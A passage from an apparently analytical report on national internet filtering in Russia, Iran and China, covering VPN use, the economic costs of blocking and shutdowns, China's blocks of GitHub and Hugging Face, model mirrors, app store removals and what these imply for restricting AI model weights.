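The difference probably comes from how people use these services. Someone can turn on a VPN just to watch a video, but a messenger has to stay connected to receive messages, and leaving a VPN on is inconvenient because many Russian sites have blocked VPN users since April. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes a Moscow interior designer who turns on her VPN to chat with friends on WhatsApp, then turns it off to buy a train ticket. She checks a second phone for messages from clients. Messengers also become less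 useful as people leave, so each user who moves to Max gives their contacts a reason to follow.

Demand for the material also affected how much got through. The block on Telegram reduced the audience of pro-government channels more than that of opposition channels, whose readers already had VPNs and knew how to use them. Novaya Gazeta calculated that pro-government channels lost 40% of their views in the second half of March, while opposition channels lost 17% (Re: Russia reports both figures).

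Most people experience the restrictions as a nuisance. A Levada Center survey in August 2026 found that two thirds of respondents had had trouble with mobile internet or messengers in the previous month, while one in five said internet restrictions had made life seriously harder. CNews' *MAR Consult* (2026) reports a commercial survey from June in which only 10% said they would give up their VPN. The survey measured intent, and people who are sure they will keep a VPN may still use it less once it becomes unreliable.

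### Iran, where most users had a VPN

Payande cites an estimate from the E-Commerce Association of the Tehran Chamber of Commerce that about 82% of Iranian internet users rely on VPNs. Filtering costs online businesses money, so the association has a reason to publicise a high number. But a high number is plausible, because Iran blocked services that much of the population already used, and before the war a VPN usually cost less than $2 a month.

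The shutdowns of 2026 made access far more expensive, and many people gave up. Filterwatch's *The Right to Internet* draws on interviews with 20 people in several Iranian cities about life without the global internet. Circumvention cost between $0.88 and $17.65 per gigabyte. At the minimum wage of about $0.48 an hour, the top price was about 37 hours' pay.

Several interviewees estimated how many people around them were still connected, and their answers ranged from 10% to 40%. A trader in Tehran knew of three people still connected out of about 30. Those who kept paying were mostly programmers, traders, freelancers and others who needed the internet for their income. Older and poorer people turned to satellite television, phone calls and domestic apps. The sample was small and not representative, but the gap between these estimates and 82% is large enough to show how much a price rise can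 reduce access, even in a country where nearly everyone knew what a VPN was.

Internet use also changed after the January blackout, even once connections returned. Filterwatch found that on 12 February traffic was still at 58.9% of its earlier level. Gmail, Google Maps and the Firefox browser were almost back to normal, but YouTube, which was not on the approved list, had not meaningfully recovered.

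### Starlink during the blackouts

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, bypasses Iran's filters and gateways because its terminals connect directly to satellites. Cutting the country's cables has no effect on it. The state can still target the terminals and their owners, and using a terminal is a crime in Iran.

During the January blackout, terminals inside Iran connected thousands of people, with volunteers sharing access, according to Filterwatch. Even 10,000 users would have been about 0.01% of the population. Hundreds of thousands of people, and possibly millions, used a decentralised messaging app that ran on parts of Iran's domestic infrastructure and let them communicate within the country without using the state's own messengers. Volunteers installed the tools and taught others to use them.

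The war made Starlink terminals much more expensive. Payande reports that hardware costing about $550 in neighbouring countries sold for as much as $2,000 in Iran. Some of Filterwatch's interviewees called Starlink a "golden opportunity" and considered buying a terminal together, but they worried that the authorities would trace them or a neighbour would report them. Sharing a terminal also meant trusting more people.

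Starlink therefore kept only a small share of Iranians online, but access to one terminal could be enough to send out a video or bring in a file.

### When determined people fail

Filters change what most people do, but they rarely stop a motivated person for long. The clearest exception is the January blackout in Iran, when skill helped little without a satellite terminal. A state can stop nearly everyone if it is willing to take its own banks and offices offline too.

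Choosing the wrong tool can also stop a determined person. When Habib and colleagues tried eight well-known alternatives to airports from Beijing in August 2025, five did not work at all, including the large commercial services NordVPN, ExpressVPN and Proton VPN. Someone arriving in China with one of these might conclude that the firewall was impassable, while people around them were using airports every day. A user who has no friend to ask may never find a service that works. Seventeen of the survey's respondents complained that they had to get past the firewall to find a service for getting past it.

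A third exception may be developing in Russia. Antipov reports that by 14 November 2026, administrators were seeing new server addresses blocked within one or two minutes on the MTS and MGTS networks, and that blocks could last one to three months. At that speed, replacing addresses is no longer practical, and operators need a better disguise or a different route. Complaints of fraud in server sales also rose from 131 in August to 379 in October, so buyers face a growing risk of paying for nothing. The reports don't show how many users lost access.

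When the Russian filter's TSPU boxes are overloaded, WhatsApp and other blocked services have at times worked again without a VPN, according to industry sources that Re: Russia cites. Officials plan to raise the filter's total capacity from 382 terabits per second in 2025 to 954 by 2030. Until then, some Russians will get past the filter without trying to.

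## What do filtering and VPN bans cost?

Raising the Russian filter's capacity to 954 terabits per second will cost an estimated 15 billion roubles (about $200 million), according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Continues Creation of Sovereign National Internet*. Equipment is the easiest cost to count because it appears in government budgets. Banks, shops, researchers and ordinary users bear most of the other costs, and estimates of those costs depend heavily on who made them and how.

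### What the state spends

Three separate Russian figures of about 60 billion roubles cover different periods. In September 2024 the digital ministry proposed spending nearly that much on TSPU equipment and software between 2025 and 2030, according to a Reuters story cited in CircleID's *Russia Invests $660 Million to Boost Internet Censorship and Block VPNs* (2024). In early 2026 Alexey Kozliuk, chairman of the VPN Guild, gave a figure of 60 billion for 2025 to 2027 alone in TechRadar's *Russia's battle against VPNs is entering a new phase* (2026). The third figure, from the draft federal budget of autumn 2026, covers 2027 to 2029.

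The draft budget is the best documented of the three. Antipov lists 19.87 billion roubles for 2027, 19.84 billion for 2028 and 19.87 billion for 2029, all for the central system that controls the TSPU boxes. The budget already in force allocated 9.87 billion to that system for 2027, about half as much. Parliament was still considering the draft in October.

Kozliuk's total is harder to reconcile with the budget. It works out at 20 billion a year, the rate Kolomychenko found in federal budget laws from 2025 onward, according to TechRadar's *Russia's censor body, Roskomnadzor, wants to block 92% of VPN apps*. But the law in force when Kozliuk spoke allotted only about 10 billion for 2027. Even if the state spent 20 billion in both 2025 and 2026, the three years would come to about 50 billion, short of his total. He may have been counting other budget lines too.

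The government has not explained why the cost doubled. Meduza's *Russia to double spending on internet traffic blocking and filtering* (2026) quotes experts who point to growing traffic, more expensive processors and memory, and sanctions that make imported parts harder to get. Russia also has yet to install TSPU boxes on networks in the Ukrainian territories it occupies. The draft sets aside another 1.04 billion roubles for a backup data centre, and Roskomnadzor plans to spend 2.27 billion on its machine-learning filter.

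Even after doubling, the sum is small for a national government. The new three-year figure is about $770 million at early 2026 exchange rates, or less than $2 per resident per year. At the same rate per person, a country with as many people as the United States would pay roughly $600 million a year, although the cost of a filter depends more on traffic than on population.

It is hard to say what the money buys. Roskomnadzor aims for 92% effectiveness against VPNs by 2030, but Kolomychenko noted that the government had not defined what that means. Antipov takes it to mean the average success rate of one method, recognising VPNs by their traffic patterns, rather than the share of VPN services blocked. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls such vague goals standard bureaucratic procedure, because they let an agency claim it spent the funds properly whatever the result.

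China publishes no budget for the Great Firewall, and the cost of its border devices alone is unknown. Ryan Fedasiuk's *Buying Silence* (2021) gives the best-known estimate of China's spending on internet censorship. It uses government budgets and procurement notices to put the total at about $6.6 billion a year, or nearly $5 per person. That total also covers the monitoring of domestic posts and public opinion, so it can't be compared directly with Russia's budget for filtering equipment.

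Government budgets also exclude the costs the state imposes on companies. Alexey Raevsky, head of the Russian security company Zecurion, estimated that detecting VPN users, as the ministry demanded in April 2026, could cost a company tens of millions of roubles a month. If twenty large platforms each spent 30 million roubles a month, the total would be 7.2 billion roubles a year, more than a third of what the state plans to spend on its own system.

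### Russia's bank failures of April 2026

At about 10 a.m. on 3 April 2026, customers of Russia's largest banks began reporting that they could not make payments, transfer money or withdraw cash. The Moscow Times' *Mass Outage Hits Sberbank and Other Major Russian Lenders* (2026) reports that Sberbank said it had restored all services by noon. Meanwhile, queues formed at shops and petrol stations that could take only cash. The Record's *Outage hits Russian banking apps* reports that turnstiles in the Moscow metro stopped accepting bank cards and that staff let passengers through free to prevent crowding.

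The cause is still disputed. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's banks face major service outages amid internet crackdown* reports that the central bank's payment card system blamed a "technical failure at one of the banks". Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, blamed the campaign against VPNs, and Bloomberg's *Russia's VPN Crackdown Caused Bank Outage, Telegram Founder Says* (2026) mentions reports that the filtering system had been overloaded. Several Russian outlets, including Forbes Russia, initially suggested that the authorities had blocked IP addresses that the banks used. Most of those articles had disappeared by the following Monday, reportedly because Roskomnadzor demanded their removal.

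The deletions suggest that Roskomnadzor disliked the explanation, but they don't show that it was correct. Durov is an interested party, since Russia was blocking his app that same week. Filtering is a plausible cause because several banks had outages at once and Russia's attempt to block Telegram in 2018 had already disrupted unrelated services. But the banks share a payment system, so a fault there could have had a similar effect.

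Later that month, services failed in Novosibirsk, Russia's third-largest city. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's VPN crackdown disrupts banks, marketplaces and government services* (2026) reports that a test of the filtering equipment at the city's main communications hub slowed nearly all traffic. A broken fibre-optic cable caused some of the disruption. The report relies on Russian media and a single IT specialist, Lolita Piven, who said the system sometimes restricts ordinary traffic that behaves like VPN traffic.

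The disruption after 15 April was mostly deliberate, because the government had told companies to turn away VPN users. Banks did so first. Product pages on the marketplaces Wildberries and Ozon then failed to load, and VPN users had trouble with Yandex's email, maps, taxis and grocery deliveries. Gosuslugi, the portal for government services, began restricting VPN users on 15 or 16 April, and the disruption reached a system for booking medical appointments. These people lost access to public services even though using a VPN is still legal in Russia.

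Alfa-Bank cut off a customer's cards and online banking because he had logged in from different regions through a VPN, according to The Moscow Times' *Банки начали блокировать карты за использование VPN* (2026). A court ruled the restrictions unlawful. This is the first known case of its kind, and logins from changing locations can also make banks suspect theft.

### Innocent sites on China's blocklist

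Researchers have counted overblocking more carefully in China. For *How Great is the Great Firewall?* (2021), Hoang, Niaki and colleagues tested 534 million domains against the firewall's name-lookup filter between April and December 2020. The filter blocked 311,000 domains, and about 41,000 of those (13%) were innocuous.

To find the overblocked domains, the researchers worked out which piece of text triggered each block by adding random letters before and after a blocked name and checking whether the filter still reacted. If the rule for example.com also blocked myexample.com, which belongs to somebody else, they counted myexample.com as overblocked. The rules for three short names, 919.com, jetos.com and 33a.com, blocked about 15,000 of the overblocked domains.

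This method finds only sites blocked because of a coincidence in spelling. It treats the blocking of every true subdomain of a blocked site as intended, so it leaves out harmless blogs on a blocked blogging service. It also doesn't measure how many people wanted to visit the sites. Most blocked domains are obscure, so the blocking may affect far fewer people than the number of sites suggests.

The filter also affects people outside China. The researchers found forged answers for 77,000 blocked domains in the records of public DNS services such as Google's and Cloudflare's, which people use around the world. Someone in another country could therefore receive China's false address for a site.

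Hoang, Dalek and colleagues (2024) found in *GFWeb* that China had since fixed nine of the ten worst rules by adding a dot before the blocked name, so that the rule no longer matched longer names. Careful engineering can therefore greatly reduce this kind of overblocking. But Henan's provincial filter did far worse. Wu and colleagues found that it had blocked 4.2 million domains at one time or another, more than five times the national total over the same period, largely because it blocked whole suffixes such as .com.au, which Australian businesses use.

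### What Iran's shutdowns cost

On 26 January 2026 Iran's communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, said the blackout was costing the economy about 5 trillion tomans a day, or a little over $30 million at the market exchange rate. Filterwatch puts the total for 18 days at 90 trillion tomans, which is the daily figure multiplied by 18. This assumes that the last days, when some services had returned, cost as much as the first days, when banks and government sites were down.

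Afshin Kolahi, a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, told a local newspaper that the wartime shutdown cost $30 million to $40 million a day and that indirect losses were probably twice that, according to the Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). IODA reports an outside estimate of about $40 million a day from FactNameh, a Persian-language fact-checking site. Over 88 days, Kolahi's figures imply direct losses of $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion, or about $8 billion to $10.5 billion with indirect losses.

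These estimates seem less reliable than their similarity suggests, because January, when most of the domestic network was down too, should have cost much more per day than the war did. They probably measure mainly the online businesses that stopped in both cases. The sources also had reasons to choose high numbers, since business groups wanted the connection back and Hashemi's ministry was defending a partial reopening.

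Daily averages also leave out damage that lasts after the connection returns. Hashemi's ministry reportedly thought online businesses could survive only about 20 days without the internet. After the reconnection in May, a gamer in Isfahan told the Associated Press that he had lost much of the audience he had built over years on YouTube and Instagram. Others in his line of work had sold their equipment to survive.

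### How the cost calculators work

Many published estimates come from calculators that need no information from inside the country. The best known is COST, which the monitoring group NetBlocks based partly on a method that Darrell West of the Brookings Institution used in 2016. It multiplies a country's daily economic output by the share that depends on the internet and by the number of days a shutdown lasts. If a country produces $1 billion a day and 6% of that depends on the internet, each day offline costs $60 million. Some versions add a further percentage for knock-on effects.

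A 2016 report by the accounting firm Deloitte for Facebook estimated daily losses per 10 million people at $23.6 million in highly connected countries, $6.6 million in moderately connected ones and $0.6 million in poorly connected ones. Applying the middle rate to Iran's 90 million people gives about $59 million a day, nearly twice Hashemi's figure. If Iran counted as highly connected, the estimate would be more than $200 million a day, so the choice of category affects the result far more than any detail of the shutdown.

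These calculators can overstate losses because they usually treat each day's digital output as lost for good. A customer who cannot order shoes on Monday may buy them on Friday, or from a shop down the street. They can also understate losses because they assign the same loss to the fiftieth day as to the first, although some firms have gone bankrupt by then. Shutdowns also tend to happen during protests and wars, which cause losses of their own. The Internet Society designed its newer calculator, NetLoss, to correct for this by using statistical estimates of how past shutdowns affected output, accounting for unrest.

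The cost of partial restrictions is even harder to estimate. Top10VPN, a VPN review site, put Russia's losses in 2025 at about $11.9 billion, or 900 to 950 billion roubles, which is less than half a per cent of the country's economic output. This estimate depends on assumptions about how much activity a throttled website or a regional mobile shutdown stops. Top10VPN also makes money from people who want VPNs, though its methods are public and news outlets often use its figures.

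Other Russian estimates vary widely. *Russia's Involuntary Digital Detox* (Donahue, 2026) cites losses of 3 to 5 billion roubles, or roughly $38 million to $64 million, in early March 2026, when the authorities cut mobile internet in Moscow. bne IntelliNews reports an estimate by the company Inssmart and Kommersant that outages could cost employers up to 500 billion roubles in April. The same estimate gives a daily range of 7.2 to 26 billion roubles, but 30 days at the upper end would come to 780 billion, well above the stated monthly maximum. Interruptions are expensive, but these estimates are too inconsistent to establish how much they cost.

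### Slower losses in research and trade

A filter can also do damage that outage figures don't include, by making it harder for people to find out what others have done. Economists had a chance to measure this when Google left China. In March 2010 Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results and moved the service to Hong Kong. The firewall then made the service unreliable, and by 2014 had blocked it almost entirely.

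In *Shadow of the Great Firewall* (2020), Yanfeng Zheng and Qinyu Wang studied the effect on inventors by comparing patents from mainland China with patents from nearby places that kept Google, before and after 2010. Mainland inventors began to draw on knowledge closer to their own fields, and Zheng and Wang estimated that the affected inventions lost about 8% of their economic value. Inventors with wide networks of collaborators were less affected, presumably because they could ask colleagues for information they could no longer look up.

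The comparison accounts for changes that affected the whole region, but not for changes specific to the mainland, such as Chinese policies that rewarded companies for filing more patents. China's total innovation also grew quickly in the following decade, so the loss is relative to what might have happened if Google had remained available. The inventors were doing lawful work and many could have used a VPN, yet a moderate inconvenience was apparently enough to narrow their search. A government that blocked a major site for sharing AI models would similarly hinder researchers who used it for permitted models.

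The evidence on trade is weaker. In 2016 the US Trade Representative added China's internet filtering to its annual list of trade barriers, saying it burdened foreign suppliers and the businesses that relied on them. But blocked companies cannot show what they would have sold. Google and Facebook might have lost to Chinese rivals anyway, and a foreign shop with a slow website may also lose sales because of customs rules or poor delivery.

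Slow connections are easier to measure than lost sales, but their causes are harder to identify. In *Characterizing Transnational Internet Performance and the Great Bottleneck of China* (2020), Pengxiong Zhu and colleagues measured download speeds between many countries and found that data entering mainland China from abroad often became very slow for hours every day, which was rare elsewhere. The slowdowns followed a daily pattern, which suggests congestion rather than inspection of particular connections. Habib and colleagues tested connections in 2025 and found that ordinary ones also fell to a tenth of their usual speed in the worst hour, while paid proxies slowed much less.

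Congestion may still be partly a policy choice, because state-owned operators decide how much cross-border capacity to build and who can buy the better routes. A foreign supplier whose site takes a minute to load in Shanghai loses customers whether or not the delay is deliberate.

### What users pay in money, privacy and safety

VPN users in Russia can lose VPN access altogether. Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) describes people who keep several VPNs installed and may still find that none works. On 20 January 2026 the VPN company Windscribe recorded a drop of almost 90% in its Russian traffic.

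When established VPNs fail, people turn to ones they know less about. In a 2016 study, Muhammad Ikram and colleagues examined 283 Android VPN apps. At least one antivirus scanner flagged malware in 38% of them, and 18% did not encrypt the traffic they carried. The apps came from Google's official store, so apps that people get through chat groups may well be worse. Donahue reports that Russia has blocked a website that tracked which VPNs were working, which makes it harder to choose carefully.

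Blocking can also make private companies inform on their customers. The Russian newspaper RBC reported that the digital ministry intended to make the largest websites help identify VPN services that Roskomnadzor had missed. A bank or shop would then collect information about its customers for the regulator. In October 2026 Meduza described plans to put companies' internal networks under strict oversight by the Federal Security Service.

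Penalties in Russia have so far been fairly mild. The fine for deliberately searching for listed extremist material is 3,000 to 5,000 roubles, or about $38 to $62, and the authorities have not applied the law widely. Companies face fines of up to 500,000 roubles for advertising a VPN. Iran is harsher. A bill that returned to its parliament in November 2025 would make it a crime to produce, distribute or use a VPN, and Filterwatch reports that the authorities have arrested or summoned internet security specialists. People who only analysed the state of the network also came under pressure, which makes it harder for the public to learn what the government is blocking.

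### The trade in access

Restrictions let anyone who can grant exceptions sell them. At times during Iran's shutdown, people in Tehran paid around $7.50 for a gigabyte of data, according to the Associated Press. By late May, 30 gigabytes cost about $2.25, so the shutdown price per gigabyte had been about 100 times the normal price.

The official paid tier, Internet Pro, was much cheaper than the black market but still out of reach for many. A technology worker named Amir-Hassan told AFP that he paid about $11 for his first 50 gigabytes (Gulf News, *Selective web access leaves most Iranians offline as elites log back on*). He could use WhatsApp and Telegram, but still needed a VPN for Instagram, X and YouTube. He bought it because his income depended on it, and some people criticised him for giving money to a government that sold access unfairly. Another man refused to pay ten times the normal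 price for "a little amount of freedom".

Access was uneven even within the professions it was meant for. Behrooz Mahmoodi-Bakhtiari, a linguist at the University of Tehran, received no offer of access, although other professors did. He could rely on the internet only on campus. The newspaper Shargh complained that the system turned a public right into a privilege that officials could hand out. The government spokeswoman, Fatemeh Mohajerani, blamed the security situation on Israel and the United States and promised a return to normal once the threat of war had passed.

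Amir-Hassan thought the scheme existed to make money. Its revenue could hardly have covered the losses to the wider economy, so profit is unlikely to explain the shutdown itself. But profit may help explain why a paid tier outlived the emergency, since the operators who sold it would lose income if everyone had the same access. Access is also unequal in Russia, though less so. Mazay Banzaev, founder of the VPN provider Amnezia, says selected organisations can keep using business VPNs because Roskomnadzor has approved them, while other companies face the same blocks as ordinary users.

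### What governments say they gain

China's government justifies filtering as a way to keep order and protect its sovereignty. The best evidence that the government benefits comes from Chen and Yang's experiment with students in Beijing, who became more sceptical of the government once they were used to reading uncensored news. Filtering therefore probably helps the leadership maintain support, but it harms citizens by keeping them uninformed.

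Some observers also see an industrial benefit. Blocking foreign platforms left the world's largest group of internet users to Chinese companies, several of which became very large. *GFWeb* links the blocking of foreign AI services in 2023 to the launch of Chinese ones soon afterwards and describes it as economic protectionism. But domestic companies have sometimes succeeded without protection. Naver in South Korea and Yandex in Russia led their home search markets while Google was freely available there. China's market was also big enough to support large companies anyway, so it's unclear how much the firewall contributed to the growth of Chinese ones.

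The security claims are the hardest to test. Blocking calls on WhatsApp and Telegram removes two channels that fraudsters use but leaves them the ordinary telephone. Iran's government called its wartime shutdown a military necessity, yet American and Israeli strikes killed the country's supreme leader and other top officials at the start of the war. Nobody can observe how the rest of the war would have gone with the internet on. Russia has the most concrete case, because drones can navigate over mobile networks. To check whether shutdowns reduce drone damage, researchers would need to compare similar attacks on regions with and without mobile internet, but Russia does not publish the military information this requires.

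## Have national filters kept software and AI model files out?

China's blocking of foreign sites that host software and AI models is the closest thing to a filter against model weights. Programmers need those sites for lawful work, and they can keep the files they download.

### GitHub's block in 2013

On 18 January 2013 the Great Firewall began cutting connections to projects on subdomains of GitHub. GitHub's main pages kept working because the site used only encrypted connections, which the firewall could not search for banned words. On 21 January the firewall began returning false addresses for all of GitHub, and the whole site became unreachable in China. Access returned on 23 January, according to *GitHub blocked in China*, an account from the time by the monitoring group GreatFire.

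Hall and colleagues attribute the block to a single repository, but GreatFire could only guess at the cause. One candidate was a browser add-on that helped people buy scarce train tickets for the new year holiday by constantly reloading the state railway's booking site. The industry ministry ordered browser companies to remove similar add-ons on the day the interference began. Another candidate was Mongol, a tool for locating the firewall's devices, although it had already been online for a month.

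The South China Morning Post's *Programmers angry over blocking of GitHub code-sharing site* described programmers' outcry as the loudest since Google closed its Chinese search service. Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, condemned the block on his microblog. The protest probably helped to end it, but the ticket add-on also disappeared from GitHub around the same time, so the censors may have lifted the block because they had got what they wanted.

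### The attack of 2015

In March 2015, somebody flooded two GitHub pages run by GreatFire with traffic. One of the pages helped readers reach the Chinese edition of The New York Times. Citizen Lab's *China's Great Cannon* (2015) traced the flood to a tool on the same network links as the Great Firewall. The tool intercepted requests from browsers outside China that were loading advertising or analytics scripts from the Chinese search company Baidu. For about 1.75% of these requests, it sent back a different script that made the browser send attack traffic.

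Baidu denied that anyone had compromised its servers. Citizen Lab attributed the tool to the Chinese government because the tool sat beside the firewall on two separate operators' networks and its forged packets had the same unusual numbering as the firewall's.

The researchers thought the attackers might have wanted to force GitHub to remove the pages. At least one of the pages was still online in November 2026, when GreatFire found interference in one of its last three tests from mainland China.

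GreatFire calls its approach "collateral freedom". It puts banned material on foreign services that China cannot block without hurting itself. GitHub suits this well because a censor has to block the whole site or none of it. In 2013 GitHub said that only three countries sent it more visits than China. Developers can't easily move to a rival, since the projects they work on are already on GitHub. China has interfered with the site several times since 2013, including for a few days in October 2023, but has not blocked it permanently.

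### Hugging Face goes dark

China has been less tolerant of Hugging Face. A user in China reported on 8 May 2023 that the site would not open. Service soon returned, but the site has been unreachable without a VPN since at least 12 September 2023, according to *Hugging Face Blocked!*, which the pseudonymous L-Squared wrote for the newsletter ChinaTalk that October. Two days after the article appeared, the company acknowledged the access problems and said there was little it could do about government rules (Matsakis, 2023, *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*).

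Berger and Shavitt (2024), in *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms*, tested the block in March and April 2024 by asking 124,728 DNS servers in China for the addresses of 61 AI sites. For Hugging Face, 98% of the answers were false and about 1% were correct. The firewall also interfered with ChatGPT and with the page for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, but not with several comparable tools. Servers in Hong Kong and Macao mostly gave correct answers. The test covered only name lookups, so it does not show how many people reached the site by other means. According to a more recent, undated thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, the main site was still blocked and a second domain, where people try out models in the browser, had also become unreachable.

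The authorities never explained the block. L-Squared thought the most likely cause was a set of rules on generative AI that took effect on 15 August 2023. The rules require AI services offered to the public to follow China's controls on online speech, and Hugging Face offered demonstrations of many models that did not follow them. The government may also have wanted to push developers towards Chinese platforms, which the same rules encourage.

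One engineer in Beijing spent nearly a month trying to get the site restored. He ran network tests, telephoned government offices that passed him from one to another, and wrote to the national cybersecurity emergency centre, saying that training models had become almost impossible. His posts on the question-and-answer site Zhihu received about 1,000 votes of support before the thread disappeared. Other users there predicted that China would inevitably fall behind in AI.

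Researchers at companies and universities often had legal VPN access, so the block affected them less than it did individual programmers and beginners. Some of the latter were afraid to use a VPN after the authorities confiscated three years' salary from a programmer who had used one. Hugging Face users' protests achieved nothing, perhaps because the site had fewer users than GitHub did in 2013, when almost the whole software industry used GitHub, and because its best-connected users could still reach it.

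### Mirrors and domestic platforms

A mirror is a site that serves copies of another site's files. HF-Mirror does this for Hugging Face, openly and under its own domain name, so people in China can download most of the same weights without a VPN. Some developers require people to apply for access to a model. Users can't log in to HF-Mirror, so for those models they still need an account and approval on Hugging Face itself.

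Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, launched its own platform, ModelScope, in November 2022. By the end of July 2023, Alibaba claimed that it had more than 1,000 models, 2 million developers and 45 million downloads. It was a poor substitute at first because rival companies were reluctant to put their models on a competitor's site. By April 2026 it hosted over 10,000 models, compared with over 1 million on Hugging Face, according to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2026). Most of the models on Hugging Face are variants of a much smaller number of popular ones, so the gap in useful models is probably smaller than the gap in totals.

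Software makers have built a way around the block into their products. Xinference, a program that runs AI models, downloads them from Hugging Face by default but switches to ModelScope when the computer's language is Simplified Chinese, according to its manual, *Download Sources*. A Chinese user may never notice the block. People who want something that neither copy holds can still use an airport, a subscription proxy service.

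### How Chinese AI fared

Chinese companies published their most successful open-weight models on Hugging Face while their own government blocked the site. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models there. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million.

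Download counts are a rough measure, since automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly and small models dominate the totals. The counts also leave out ModelScope, where much of the Chinese use takes place. But other evidence is consistent with them. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models took the lead in a public ranking of open models by human judges in December 2024. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Chinese families account for 60.5% of open-weight use among research papers that use a single family of models.

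The predictions of decline posted on Zhihu were wrong, probably because developers could get the files anyway. This doesn't mean the block helped. Chinese laboratories had money, skilled researchers and a large home market, and the block barely separated them from foreign work. It may have harmed students and hobbyists who gave up, but nobody counts them.

China's experience is therefore weak evidence about a ban on model weights. Beijing blocked a website but tolerated copies of its contents, including copies hosted by one of China's largest companies. Its rules applied to what companies did with models. For instance, draft requirements published in late 2023 would have barred providers of public chatbots from building on foundation models that had not been registered with the regulator. No rule aimed at weights prohibited people from simply having them. The block could therefore achieve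 Beijing's goal of keeping unapproved chatbots from the public even while the files moved freely.

### When the copies closed

China came closer to acting against copies with Docker Hub, an American library of container images, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. The site became unreachable from China in May 2023, but developers hardly needed it because Chinese cloud companies and universities ran copies, called mirrors. In early June 2024 the major mirrors, including those run by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, closed or restricted their service at nearly the same time. Some universities limited their mirrors to people on campus.

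AppInChina's *Does Docker Hub Work in China?* says that the mirrors "were required to shut down" but does not identify who required it. AppInChina sells services to foreign software companies and offers a domestic registry as the solution, so it has an interest in describing the old route as closed. QVQNetwork (2024), a smaller operator that ran a mirror of open-source software, announced in October 2024 that it would close because of concerns about regulation and compliance in China.

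Two years later, copies were available again. A guide for Chinese developers, *2026 年 5 月国内可用 Docker 镜像源列表与配置方法* (2026), lists several domestic sources, including one from Alibaba tied to the user's account and one from Tencent that works only inside Tencent's cloud. The guide warns that any of them may stop working and advises companies to keep their own copies on internal servers.

The episode suggests that a government can close well-known mirrors within days, because their operators are large and identifiable and want to stay on good terms with it. Users still had access, but it was less convenient and came through copies that were more scattered and more private. A ban on model weights would probably have a similar result, with less trouble for users, because weights do not need regular security updates as container images do. Even without a ban, open-weight models spread quickly beyond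 their first host. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that deleting the original copy of a modified model does not remove it from circulation once other people have repackaged it and posted it under separate accounts and on other sites.

### App stores

Phone apps are easier to control than files on a website, because most people get them from one of two stores. On 29 July 2017, Apple told ExpressVPN that it had removed the company's app from the Chinese store. ExpressVPN's first checks suggested that all the major VPN apps for the iPhone had gone from the store (Squires, 2021, *Apple cooperation with authoritarian governments*).

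Russia adopted this method later and has used it more heavily. Apple removed 7 apps at the Russian authorities' request in 2022, 12 in 2023, 171 in 2024 and 1,213 in 2025, according to Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia’s internet regulator’s request in 2025* (2026). The 2025 figure was more than half of the 2,045 apps Apple removed that year at the request of governments worldwide. Apple does not name the apps, but the Russian outlet iStories believes that most were VPNs. Google's figures support this indirectly, since Roskomnadzor sent Google 801 demands in 2025 to remove circumvention services.

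The Apple Censorship Project found that 98 VPN apps were unavailable in Russia's App Store by September 2024, and that Apple had removed nearly 60 of them since July, although the authorities had acknowledged only 25 (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Apple removes nearly 60 additional VPNs from its Russian App Store*, 2024).

Totals for other countries also need careful reading. Apple removed 1,307 apps in China in 2024, but 1,131 of them were games that lacked the licence Chinese law requires, according to Heise's *Apple's App Store transparency report*.

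The removals have gaps. Apple removes an app only from the store of the country that demanded it. When Apple hid more than two dozen VPN apps in Russia in March 2026, people who had already installed them could keep using them, according to www1.ru's *Apple removes dozens of blocking bypass apps from Russian App Store* (2026). Google has mostly resisted such requests, according to TechRadar's *Apple removes AdGuard’s TrustTunnel from Russian App Store amid censorship push*. Android users can also install apps from outside Google's store.

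Removing a VPN from the app store also harms its existing users, though, because an iPhone app that cannot update will eventually stop working as the filter changes.

The United States has used the same method. In January 2025 Apple withdrew 39 apps by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, from its American store to comply with a law against apps controlled by foreign adversaries. The law did not require inspecting anyone's internet traffic. Apple restored the apps on 13 February after an executive order, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*.

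### Banning the DeepSeek app but not the model

In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its R1 model through its app and website, and also let people download the weights under a licence that allowed almost any use. On 30 January Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February, also over privacy, and allowed them again in April. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices.

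Surfshark, a VPN company, counts 14 government bans on leading chatbots in 13 countries and lists DeepSeek as the one restricted most often. Surfshark gains from publicising bans because its customers include people who want to get around them.

The Italian and South Korean measures did not restrict the model weights. The regulators objected that the service sent personal data to a company in China, and a copy of the model on an Italian computer sends nothing there. Microsoft added R1 to its own cloud service on 29 January, the day before the Italian order. A European company could therefore use the same model without using the app or breaking the rule that had removed it.

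Some critics of Chinese AI object to the models themselves, because of political bias or possible hidden flaws, and an app ban does not address that objection. A government that shared it would have to act against Hugging Face, Microsoft and other hosts, and then against copies in private hands. The DeepSeek bans did neither, so they are evidence only about how to remove a service. Even that was an easy case, because both app stores comply with orders in democracies.

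### Hard drives in Cuba

The largest known system for sharing files without the internet is Cuba's *paquete semanal*, or weekly package, a collection of about a terabyte of films, television series, music, phone apps, software updates and classified advertisements. *El Paquete Semanal*, a 2018 study in Havana by Michaelanne Dye and colleagues, describes how a few compilers assemble the material, distributors carry it on hard drives, and customers copy what they want for a small fee.

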